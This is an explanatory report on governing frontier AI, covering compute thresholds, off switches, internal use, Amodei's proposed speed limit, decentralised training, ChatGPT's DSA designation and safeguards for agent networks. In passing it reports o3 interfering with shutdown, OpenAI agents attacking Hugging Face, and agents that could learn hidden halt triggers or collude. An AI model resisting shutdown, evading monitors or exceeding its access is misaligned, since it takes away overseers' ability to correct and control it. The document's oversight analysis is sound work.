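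The size of Anthropic's speedup is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main statistical estimate, that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its progress, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

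Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a shortage of compute will hold back software progress, but outsiders can't check it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

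Public data show less acceleration. Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up from 6 to 14 points a year when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and the highest scores have followed a straight line since. An earlier Epoch AI report found that the speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with no change in the underlying rate, but thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out.

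If METR is right, the process resembles Tyler's idea of a company as the seed. People and models at Anthropic are improving the next models together, with no clear starting date. Tyler expected "extremely rapid progress" even without a sudden jump, and a gradual start could still lead to the intelligence explosion Yudkowsky described if the returns rise as people do less of the work.

### The forecasts for 2027

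The METR assessment led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to move its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

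They calculate from METR's figures that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
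| Extend the trend in Anthropic's share of automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, whose staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The group has also revised its forecasts before. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They said they were relying less on time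 horizons because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Extrapolating from METR's data gives September's leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real research work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

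The comparison has weaknesses, since some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which has published less, may be ahead of both companies. Both findings could still be correct, because METR's twofold estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. AI could double the pace of progress on problems with checkable answers while people still do much of the messier work. In that case, forecasts of fully automated research in 2027 depend on models getting much better at the messier work within about a year.

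The dates also depend on what people decide to do. Tyler thought people would want a "controlled ascent", in which they review what the machines have written before letting them go further. Some AI company leaders now propose a waiting period before a much stronger model is allowed to help build its successor.

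## What can overseers do when the machine sits in a few large data centres?

Anyone who wants to enforce a limit on AI development, such as a waiting period, first has to know who is training what. This is easier when training happens in large data centres, because they are hard to hide and few companies can afford one.

### Compute as a lever

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full account of how governments could regulate AI through its hardware. Their argument rests on four properties of compute:

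- Large amounts are easy to detect, because a big training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
- Its owner can withhold it. A chip is a physical object that somebody can refuse to sell or rent, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.
- Officials can count it, since the number of chips, their speed and the running time give a total.
- It comes from few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

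Some of the policies they discussed would be fairly simple, such as requiring cloud companies and developers to report large training runs. Others need years of research, such as hardware that blocks a risky run until several parties have approved it. The 19 authors disagreed about which of these policies, if any, would be desirable. They also warned that monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and that control over compute could concentrate power. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

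Because officials can count compute, lawmakers can use it to decide which models a law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate the total before training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by about 6.

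Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 120 billion parameters it takes 1.08 × 10²⁵, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

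Nobody will cross the EU's threshold by accident on a home computer, but the Colossus 2 data centre, running at 30 per cent of its full speed, would reach it in about three hours. Very few models exceeded the threshold when EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, but it no longer separates the strongest models from the rest.

The compute threshold can also miss a strong model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold, while Kimi K2.5 took little more than half of it and scored about the same. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same legal category because of its abilities or number of users, but somebody has to notice the model first. Lowering the threshold would catch more efficient models like Kimi K2.5, along with many harmless ones.

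A training threshold also does not distinguish between a model that runs as one copy and one that runs as a hundred thousand. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models could be dangerous despite using little compute. The threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, and is most useful for deciding which developers have to test their models and answer questions.

### Connected from the start

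Early debates about AI safety often pictured a sealed machine that could communicate only with its keepers, who could let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played such a machine in a text conversation, each time with someone who was sure they could keep it in. Both people let him out, and he never published the conversations. People argued afterwards about whether a human gatekeeper could be trusted, but both sides assumed that the machine would be sealed in and that people would control whether it got out.

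A commercial system on a server has no such moment of release. Customers pay for Muse and Dots because these agents can reach the web and the customers' accounts. Access is therefore the default, and a safety officer who wants to restrict it has to justify the lost revenue and the complaints, whereas a sealed machine stays isolated unless someone justifies connecting it.

Many people also decide separately what the system can access. One user connects an inbox, another adds a bank card, and an engineer lets an agent change the company's code. Each choice may be sensible, but nobody decides how much the system as a whole should be able to access.

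In return, the company can see how the system behaves with millions of people, which it could not do with a sealed machine, and can change the system for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with its Sydney chatbot. Developers still test models in isolation, though the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated too. An overseer who assumes that a system is already connected has to plan how to take access away quickly and at a cost the company will accept.

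### Who can switch it off?

A data centre has many off switches, and different people control them.

| Step | Who can take it | What else stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one agent's access | The user or the developer | Little | The agent itself, and anything it has already set in motion |
| Stop running a model | The developer | Every product that depends on the model | Saved copies and other models |
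| Cut off a tenant | The owner of the chips | Everything the tenant runs at that site | The tenant's work at other sites |
| Cut the power | The site's owner, the electricity company or a government | Every tenant's work | Copies elsewhere |

The people who can make the most drastic shutdowns often know the least about the problem. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and could cut off Anthropic, but Anthropic's staff can see what its models are doing. Colossus 2 has three users, so cutting the power because of one company's model would also stop the other two companies' work. A developer can act more precisely, but it also loses the most money by acting. At Knight Capital, losses grew while staff looked for the fault, which suggests that a company should decide in advance who may stop a model without knowing what is wrong with it.

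A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the law California passed a year later has no such requirement. In the EU, the Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawal protects customers, but it doesn't necessarily stop the company from using the model itself.

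Copies complicate oversight. A trained model is a file, and a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers keep backups because training a replacement could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Cloud software is also designed to restart work on another machine when one fails, so to stop a model, engineers have to stop both the machines and the software that assigns work to them.

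Backups help overseers, though. A company that can restart its model tomorrow loses only a day's business by stopping it today, so it can act on weaker evidence. A stored copy also does nothing until somebody runs it, and running many copies of a large model takes hardware that overseers can find. The need for hardware is a weaker safeguard with open-weight models, because their developers can't recall them and the smaller ones run on ordinary computers.

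#### Agents that don't mind

An off switch is less useful if the system tries to stop people from using it. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, considered a machine that chooses whatever action it expects to produce the most gold. Being switched off means less gold, so the machine would resist. Tyler's solution was to change what the machine values:

value of being switched off = expected value of staying on

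If the machine expects to mine another 1,000 tonnes, its designers make being switched off worth 1,000 tonnes to it. If it later expects to mine only 5 tonnes, that value falls to 5. The machine then gains nothing by resisting the switch or by provoking people into pressing it.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described an objection that he credited to Carl Shulman. The machine might doubt whether it should switch itself off, and even a small doubt would matter if switching off by mistake meant an enormous loss. Tyler replied that the designers decide how large this loss is, so they can remove it. This answers Shulman's objection, but a machine that is exactly indifferent to being switched off also has no reason to keep the switch working, and would disable it if that saved a little time.

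Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked on a related problem in systems that learn from rewards. As the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) describes, they wanted a supervisor to be able to interrupt an agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They found that one common algorithm, Q-learning, already had this property, while another, Sarsa, needed modification. The two differ in how they estimate the value of an action:

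Q-learning: reward now + discounted value of the *best* next action

Sarsa: reward now + discounted value of the next action *actually taken*

Suppose a supervisor stops a robot whenever it goes into the yard. The learning algorithm Sarsa includes those forced stops in its estimates, so the robot learns that going into the yard brings less reward and changes its behaviour. Q-learning bases its estimates on the robot taking the best action at every later step, so the stops don't affect them in the long run. The researchers did not know whether all algorithms could be made safe to interrupt.

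Today's language models are further from Tyler's picture, because developers train them and then test what they do instead of writing down what they value. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, while working through a set of maths problems, interfered with a scheduled shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It still interfered in 7 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. These were artificial tests of a model that is now old, and they don't explain why it interfered. Even so, the results show that developers can't assume a model will be indifferent to being shut down.

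Tyler also asked what has to stop before an agent counts as off. The question is still relevant because a machine may build other machines or hire subcontractors that could carry on with the job after it stops. A personal agent that has hired a freelance programmer and scheduled 50 emails isn't entirely off when its server shuts down. Tyler proposed first putting the agent into a quiet state, in which its best option is to call off whatever it has started. It should treat its own helpers as parts of itself and switch them off, and keep a list of subcontractors so it can tell them to stop.

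Tyler thought such steps would be "pretty effective", provided people also switched the machine off regularly and inspected it. But he saw that they would be reluctant to do this with something so useful, just as nobody shuts down Google every month to inspect it.

### The models that outsiders don't see

Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, often before or without releasing it. The company's most capable system may therefore be in use for months before outsiders can test it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the situation on 15 July 2026, when the company had not released its strongest model. Anthropic called it Model 2 and judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

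The report claims that a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims conflict with what its developer intended, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's internal use than through customers' use. This is plausible, because an agent inside the company may be able to change the company's code, run experiments and help train the next model, which a customer's agent usually can't do.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies took part voluntarily, and the law has only begun to cover this risk.

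| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP, with stricter duties for companies whose annual revenue is above $500 million | The same as California's |
| Internal use | Mostly outside the Act until the company puts the model on the market | Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Close to California's |
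| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's development, which partly fills the gap in oversight before release.

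California's law deals most directly with internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage the risk of a model evading their oversight, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But developers write their own risk summaries, which the state keeps confidential, and they don't need the state's permission to train a model or use one internally. The maximum fine for a violation is also small for these companies. By Epoch AI's estimate, the New Carlisle data centre alone has cost 39,000 times as much.

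#### Can an outside reviewer check?

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much a reviewer can find out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

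That reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

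METR staff had much better access for their study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. This time Anthropic used its right to redact, and METR reports that the company wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and it will apply to most of the evidence that matters here. The evaluators learned more with better access, but the public still has to take much of what they learned on trust.

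### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements:

- developers would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test the models and audit the developers
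- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'
- a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance
- governments would help set the pace of frontier development, with the power to block risky training

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

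As a speed limit, Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which it says it may lengthen. The company also delayed training its next model from November until at least January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

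A waiting period has little effect while each generation of models takes months to develop. If a new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets the company back 7 days at the new speed, and a 90-day wait sets it back 45. The wait matters more if generations get shorter. In a chain where every model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. Such a rule would prevent the runaway case, in which each improvement arrives faster than the last. But enforcing it depends on evaluators inside the company, because satellite images can't show whether a chip is serving customers or being used to develop the next model.

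The proposals have drawn criticism from opposite directions. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because a company that has just gone public can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Amodei had already acknowledged the accusation in September.

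Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a rule written the same way would hold back the leader but not a company catching up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the rules should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. An industry trying to escape regulation would normally ask for the opposite. Much would still depend on who wrote the details, such as what counts as advancing the frontier.

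Other critics think the plan asks for far too little. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. On his optimistic assumption that six generations separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Mowshowitz agrees with several of the legal proposals but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and points out that the company is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example.

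Both critics are right that 14 days is too short to evaluate a powerful new model thoroughly. For now, the 14-day period may be mainly useful as a trial to show Anthropic and its evaluators whether a company can keep a new model away from its own researchers at all.

### Could training leave the data centre?

All compute-based oversight assumes that frontier training needs large installations with identifiable owners, but developers are now learning to train models across distant sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers and no central organisation is in charge.

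#### One company, many sites

Distributed training is close to what the largest companies already do. Epoch AI worked out how a company could carry out a 10-gigawatt training run by building data centres next to 23 power plants in the eastern United States and linking them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each site would process part of the data, and the sites would combine their results every few seconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most 5 days to a run of about 100 days.

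This makes electricity less of an obstacle to AI companies, but it doesn't help them hide. Each of the 23 sites would draw at least 300 megawatts. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier run, however many buildings they put it in. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and the work of laying the fibre would be easy to spot. Cloud companies also know who rents their machines, but each sees only the part of a training run that it hosts, so they would have to share this information with officials.

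A regulator who wanted to stop such a run would still have one company to deal with.

#### Volunteers on the internet

Home internet connections are the main technical obstacle to decentralised training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. For each update to the model, every computer has to exchange its proposed changes to all the parameters with the others. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about 8 days. Training V3 took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

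Researchers have found ways to train a model with much less communication between computers. With a method called DiLoCo, each computer can make up to 500 updates by itself before it compares results with the others, and the finished model is only slightly worse. Developers can also have the computers round the numbers they send from 32 bits each to 8 or even 4. The start-up Prime Intellect used both techniques to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread across several continents. The computers worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results.

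These savings require extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that a network of 10,000 computers would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model. It still concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at the scale of today's frontier models.

The volunteers would have trouble finding enough computers. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models. They had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. The growth would have to continue until then, and earlier networks give a rough idea of how far it might go:

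| Network | What it gathered | Training run it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Largest decentralised runs by 2025 | A few hundred to about a thousand processors at a time | Up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days |
| Bitcoin | About $30 billion of equipment, the price of a one-gigawatt AI site | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

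A network the size of Folding@home could therefore cross the EU's threshold, but it would provide only about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training compute. Even that may be an overestimate, since Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins and training AI are very different kinds of calculation. A network the size of Bitcoin's could train a frontier model, but people bought Bitcoin equipment because it earned them money, so a training network would need some way to pay its members. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. That forecast seems sound unless frontier developers slow down considerably, as Amodei is asking them to do.

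A change in training methods could also bring the date forward. When a model learns by trial and error, most of the work is generating attempts at a problem, and the computers that do this rarely need to communicate. Prime Intellect has already used hundreds of contributors' machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Transformer warns that governments could find such training harder to track if it becomes a larger part of development.

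Decentralised networks could also reduce the power of a few large companies, and they might let people contribute private data to a model without handing it over. Kryś and colleagues mention both benefits, but they also describe how such a network could end up with no off switch. In a fully peer-to-peer system, the computers would organise the work among themselves, and if some dropped out, the rest would continue. When they wrote, no training network was fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for that. If one of them succeeded, a regulator could find thousands of participants but nobody able to stop the training, because each could switch off only one computer.

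## Who is answerable when the system is a search service or a network with many owners?

The laws on frontier developers assume that one company trains a model and answers for it. That assumption fits badly when an AI reaches the public as a search service, because the law then regulates the service and not the model behind it. It fits even worse when a network's agents belong to hundreds of owners.

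### ChatGPT becomes a search engine in law

On 31 August 2026 the EU put ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online services. The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", and Reddit and the games service Roblox as "very large online platforms" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under these strictest rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

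The EU's Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as a service that lets people enter queries on any subject to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results "in any format". A written paragraph can therefore count as a search result. The strictest rules apply once a search engine averages at least 45 million active users a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. An active user is someone who has entered a query and seen the results.

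*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million such users in the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to September, 54 per cent more than a year earlier.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then:

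- assess the risks its service creates at least once a year, including risks to elections, public security, fundamental rights, health and children, and also before it adds any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks
- take reasonable and effective measures to reduce them
- pay for an independent audit every year, and give the auditors access to data and premises
- give approved researchers data for studying the risks
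- publish regular transparency reports and a searchable record of the advertisements it shows

The research access could be especially useful, since outsiders have had to take so much on trust. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers without official approval are still allowed to collect whatever is publicly accessible on a service. This second right will probably achieve less with ChatGPT than with a social network, because most of ChatGPT's answers go to one person in private.

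The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's cap for developers of general-purpose models. Peers (2026) describes the steps before a fine: requests for information, an investigation, a preliminary finding and a final decision. A company can avoid the fine by making binding commitments to change its practices, and it faces daily penalties if it ignores a decision against it. The process is slow. The Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, according to SHMA, a law firm. OpenAI would probably replace its main model several times during a case of that length.

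### What the designation leaves out

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, uses a local election to illustrate the limits of the DSA's search rules. The rules should cover ChatGPT's answer when somebody asks it to name the candidates, but they may not cover a conversation about which candidate to vote for, where misinformation could do more harm.

The Commission seems to have treated ChatGPT as a single service rather than separating search from chat. It called ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" in a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. MLex reports that a group of members of the European Parliament has asked whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

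Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission has covered only part of an app before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. But they also see a way to cover ChatGPT's chat function, because OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and the same model produces both the search answers and the conversation. This reading is reasonable, because an auditor could hardly examine how ChatGPT chooses and summarises sources without examining the model.

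The DSA is even less able to reach internal use, because it applies to services that companies offer to people in the EU and not to a model that only the developer's own staff use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, and the danger they posed didn't depend on how many Europeans use ChatGPT to search. A user threshold measures how many people a service can influence, whereas a compute threshold is a rough guide to what a model can do. A very capable model with ten thousand users would fall below the DSA's threshold, and so would an open-weight model that people run on their own computers without reporting to anyone.

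#### Does search law fit?

The best argument for the designation is that people use ChatGPT to search. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite an estimate that it searches the web for 46 per cent of queries. They also cite the AI Act's preamble, under which a chatbot can count as a search engine if it searches the web and works the results into its answer. Google and Bing now put AI-written answers above their links, so a narrower definition would treat similar answers differently depending on which company provided them.

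Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a kind of search engine even with web access switched off. In their view, its parameters serve as an index, because training compresses much of the web into them and the model can draw on this knowledge to answer a question about almost anything. This stretches the definition too far. A model answering from its parameters doesn't search websites, and it often can't identify which page a fact came from. By the same reasoning, an open-weight model running on an offline laptop would be a search engine.

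Tobias Mast, a media law researcher, considers the Commission's decision defensible and the DSA a good starting point, though he finds that some of its rules don't fit a chatbot perfectly. Mast (2026) explains in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the DSA's drafters had in mind services that pass on or store other people's content, and that even ordinary search engines were a special case. A chatbot also creates its own content. The legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the act's three basic categories of transmitting, temporarily storing and hosting information. He added that a chatbot's content policies are hard to review because the company builds some of them into the system instead of writing them down as rules.

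The choice of category could also affect who is liable for harm. A company that hosts users' posts is generally not liable for an illegal one until it knows about it, and must then remove it quickly. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have suggested that its answers were somebody else's content, and so might have given OpenAI this protection. The exemption covers only information that a user has provided, which limits this risk. It could plausibly cover instructions that a user writes for a customised chatbot, but on the wording of the act it shouldn't cover text that OpenAI's model writes.

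Mast sensibly suggests that the AI Act should deal with risks from the model and the DSA with the service as people use it. Search law would then add to the AI Act without replacing it. This division would not cover models that companies use internally, and it works only when a regulator can name the company that provides the service.

### Four layers for a network without a developer

No single company is answerable for a network in which agents from many firms find and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed that general intelligence might first appear in such a network, also set out a plan for making one safer. The plan has four layers, so that one can fail without the others failing.

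| Layer | What it is for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Sets the rules under which agents trade | Verified identities, automatic halts, charges for harm, limits on what each agent can reach |
| Baseline safety | Keeps unreliable agents out | Tests of resistance to manipulation, a working off switch, a separate sandbox for each agent |
| Monitoring | Finds problems that nobody foresaw | Real-time measures of risk, trained human overseers, searches for tightly linked groups |
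| Regulation | Adds authority from outside the market | Liability, insurance, safety standards, limits on concentrated power |

The agents would trade inside a sandbox, a controlled environment separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They could reach the outside world only through channels that the overseers have defined and can close.

#### Identity

Each agent would sign its messages with a private cryptographic key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. A central directory would connect the public key to a person or company with a verified legal identity, and an agent without an entry couldn't trade. Agents created by other agents would need entries too.

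Suppose a travel company's agent hires a translation agent, which creates a helper, and the helper posts a customer's passport number online. An investigator could look in the directory for the key that signed the post and find the translation company. Without the directory, the investigator might trace the post only to a program that no longer exists.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues similarly proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier so that whoever deals with it can look up information about it. This is more useful than identifying the model, because two copies of one model can have different instructions, owners and permissions. They thought identifiers were most justified where an AI can have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts people.

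An identifier shows who registered an agent but doesn't make the agent safe. Anyone who steals the agent's private key can sign in its name, and the registered owner may be a shell company with no money. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also require agents to post a bond before taking on high-stakes work. The owner would lose the bond if an independent check found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

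#### Automatic halts

The halts would work like those on stock exchanges, but price changes would not be the only trigger. Others could include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the computing power, or agents producing new tools unusually fast. The first response might be a higher fee or a limit on how often certain agents can act. The last resort would be to pause all nonessential activity until somebody has worked out what happened.

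If agents normally make 10,000 transactions a minute and the rate starts doubling every minute, a limit of 40,000 a minute stops the growth after two minutes. Without the limit, a human supervisor who took ten minutes to respond would face about 10 million transactions a minute.

Capable agents might learn the limit and stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to vary the triggers and keep them secret, as auditors do with some of their checks. But honest owners can't design their agents to avoid a limit they don't know about. The system also has to track every task that the halted agents have delegated, and restart those tasks safely after a false alarm.

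#### Charges for harm to others

An agent's owner has little reason to prevent harm to other people. Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to a database that many agents search. An agent that fills the database with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. It would therefore pay a fee for each entry, which rises the more the entry resembles existing ones.

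Suppose an agent adds an entry that is useless to other agents and raises the cost of each search by a hundredth of a cent. If the other agents make 100,000 searches, the entry costs them $10 in total. With a $10 fee, the agent would add the entry only if it were worth more than $10 to the agent's owner.

The method suits harms that are small, frequent and easy to measure. Even then it can go wrong, because duplicates are sometimes useful as backups, as the paper concedes. Nobody could set the right fee in advance for an agent that might leak medical records or help attack a power station, so those cases call for limits on access.

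#### Tightly linked groups

Monitors could draw the network as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line between any two that regularly work together. In a network of 10,000 agents with 20 partners each, lines connect about 0.2 per cent of all pairs. A group of 8 agents with lines between 25 of its 28 pairs, or 89 per cent, would be easy to spot.

Many such groups will be harmless, so Tomašev and colleagues would look more closely only when a group also accumulates resources or suddenly solves much harder problems. Overseers could then quarantine the group or cap its computing power. Finding these groups depends on reliable identities, because agents can copy themselves, disappear and return, or act through proxies. If agents aren't linked to their owners, one company's 500 agents could look like 500 independent traders.

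### Is a network easier to govern than a single AI?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be "a more governable substrate" than a single advanced AI. Overseers can't yet read most of what happens inside a large model, but they can record what agents send to one another. They can also slow these exchanges, separate groups of agents and decide which agent is responsible for which job. When several agents divide a task, each has to hand over its part, so their messages show intermediate results that might otherwise stay inside a single model.

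But the comparison credits the network with advantages that a single AI could also have. A developer can log every web page a model reads, every tool it uses and every payment it makes, and can require approval for each. The benefit comes from controlling these channels, however many agents use them. A single AI also has an owner who can install the controls, whereas the competing firms in a network must first agree on them.

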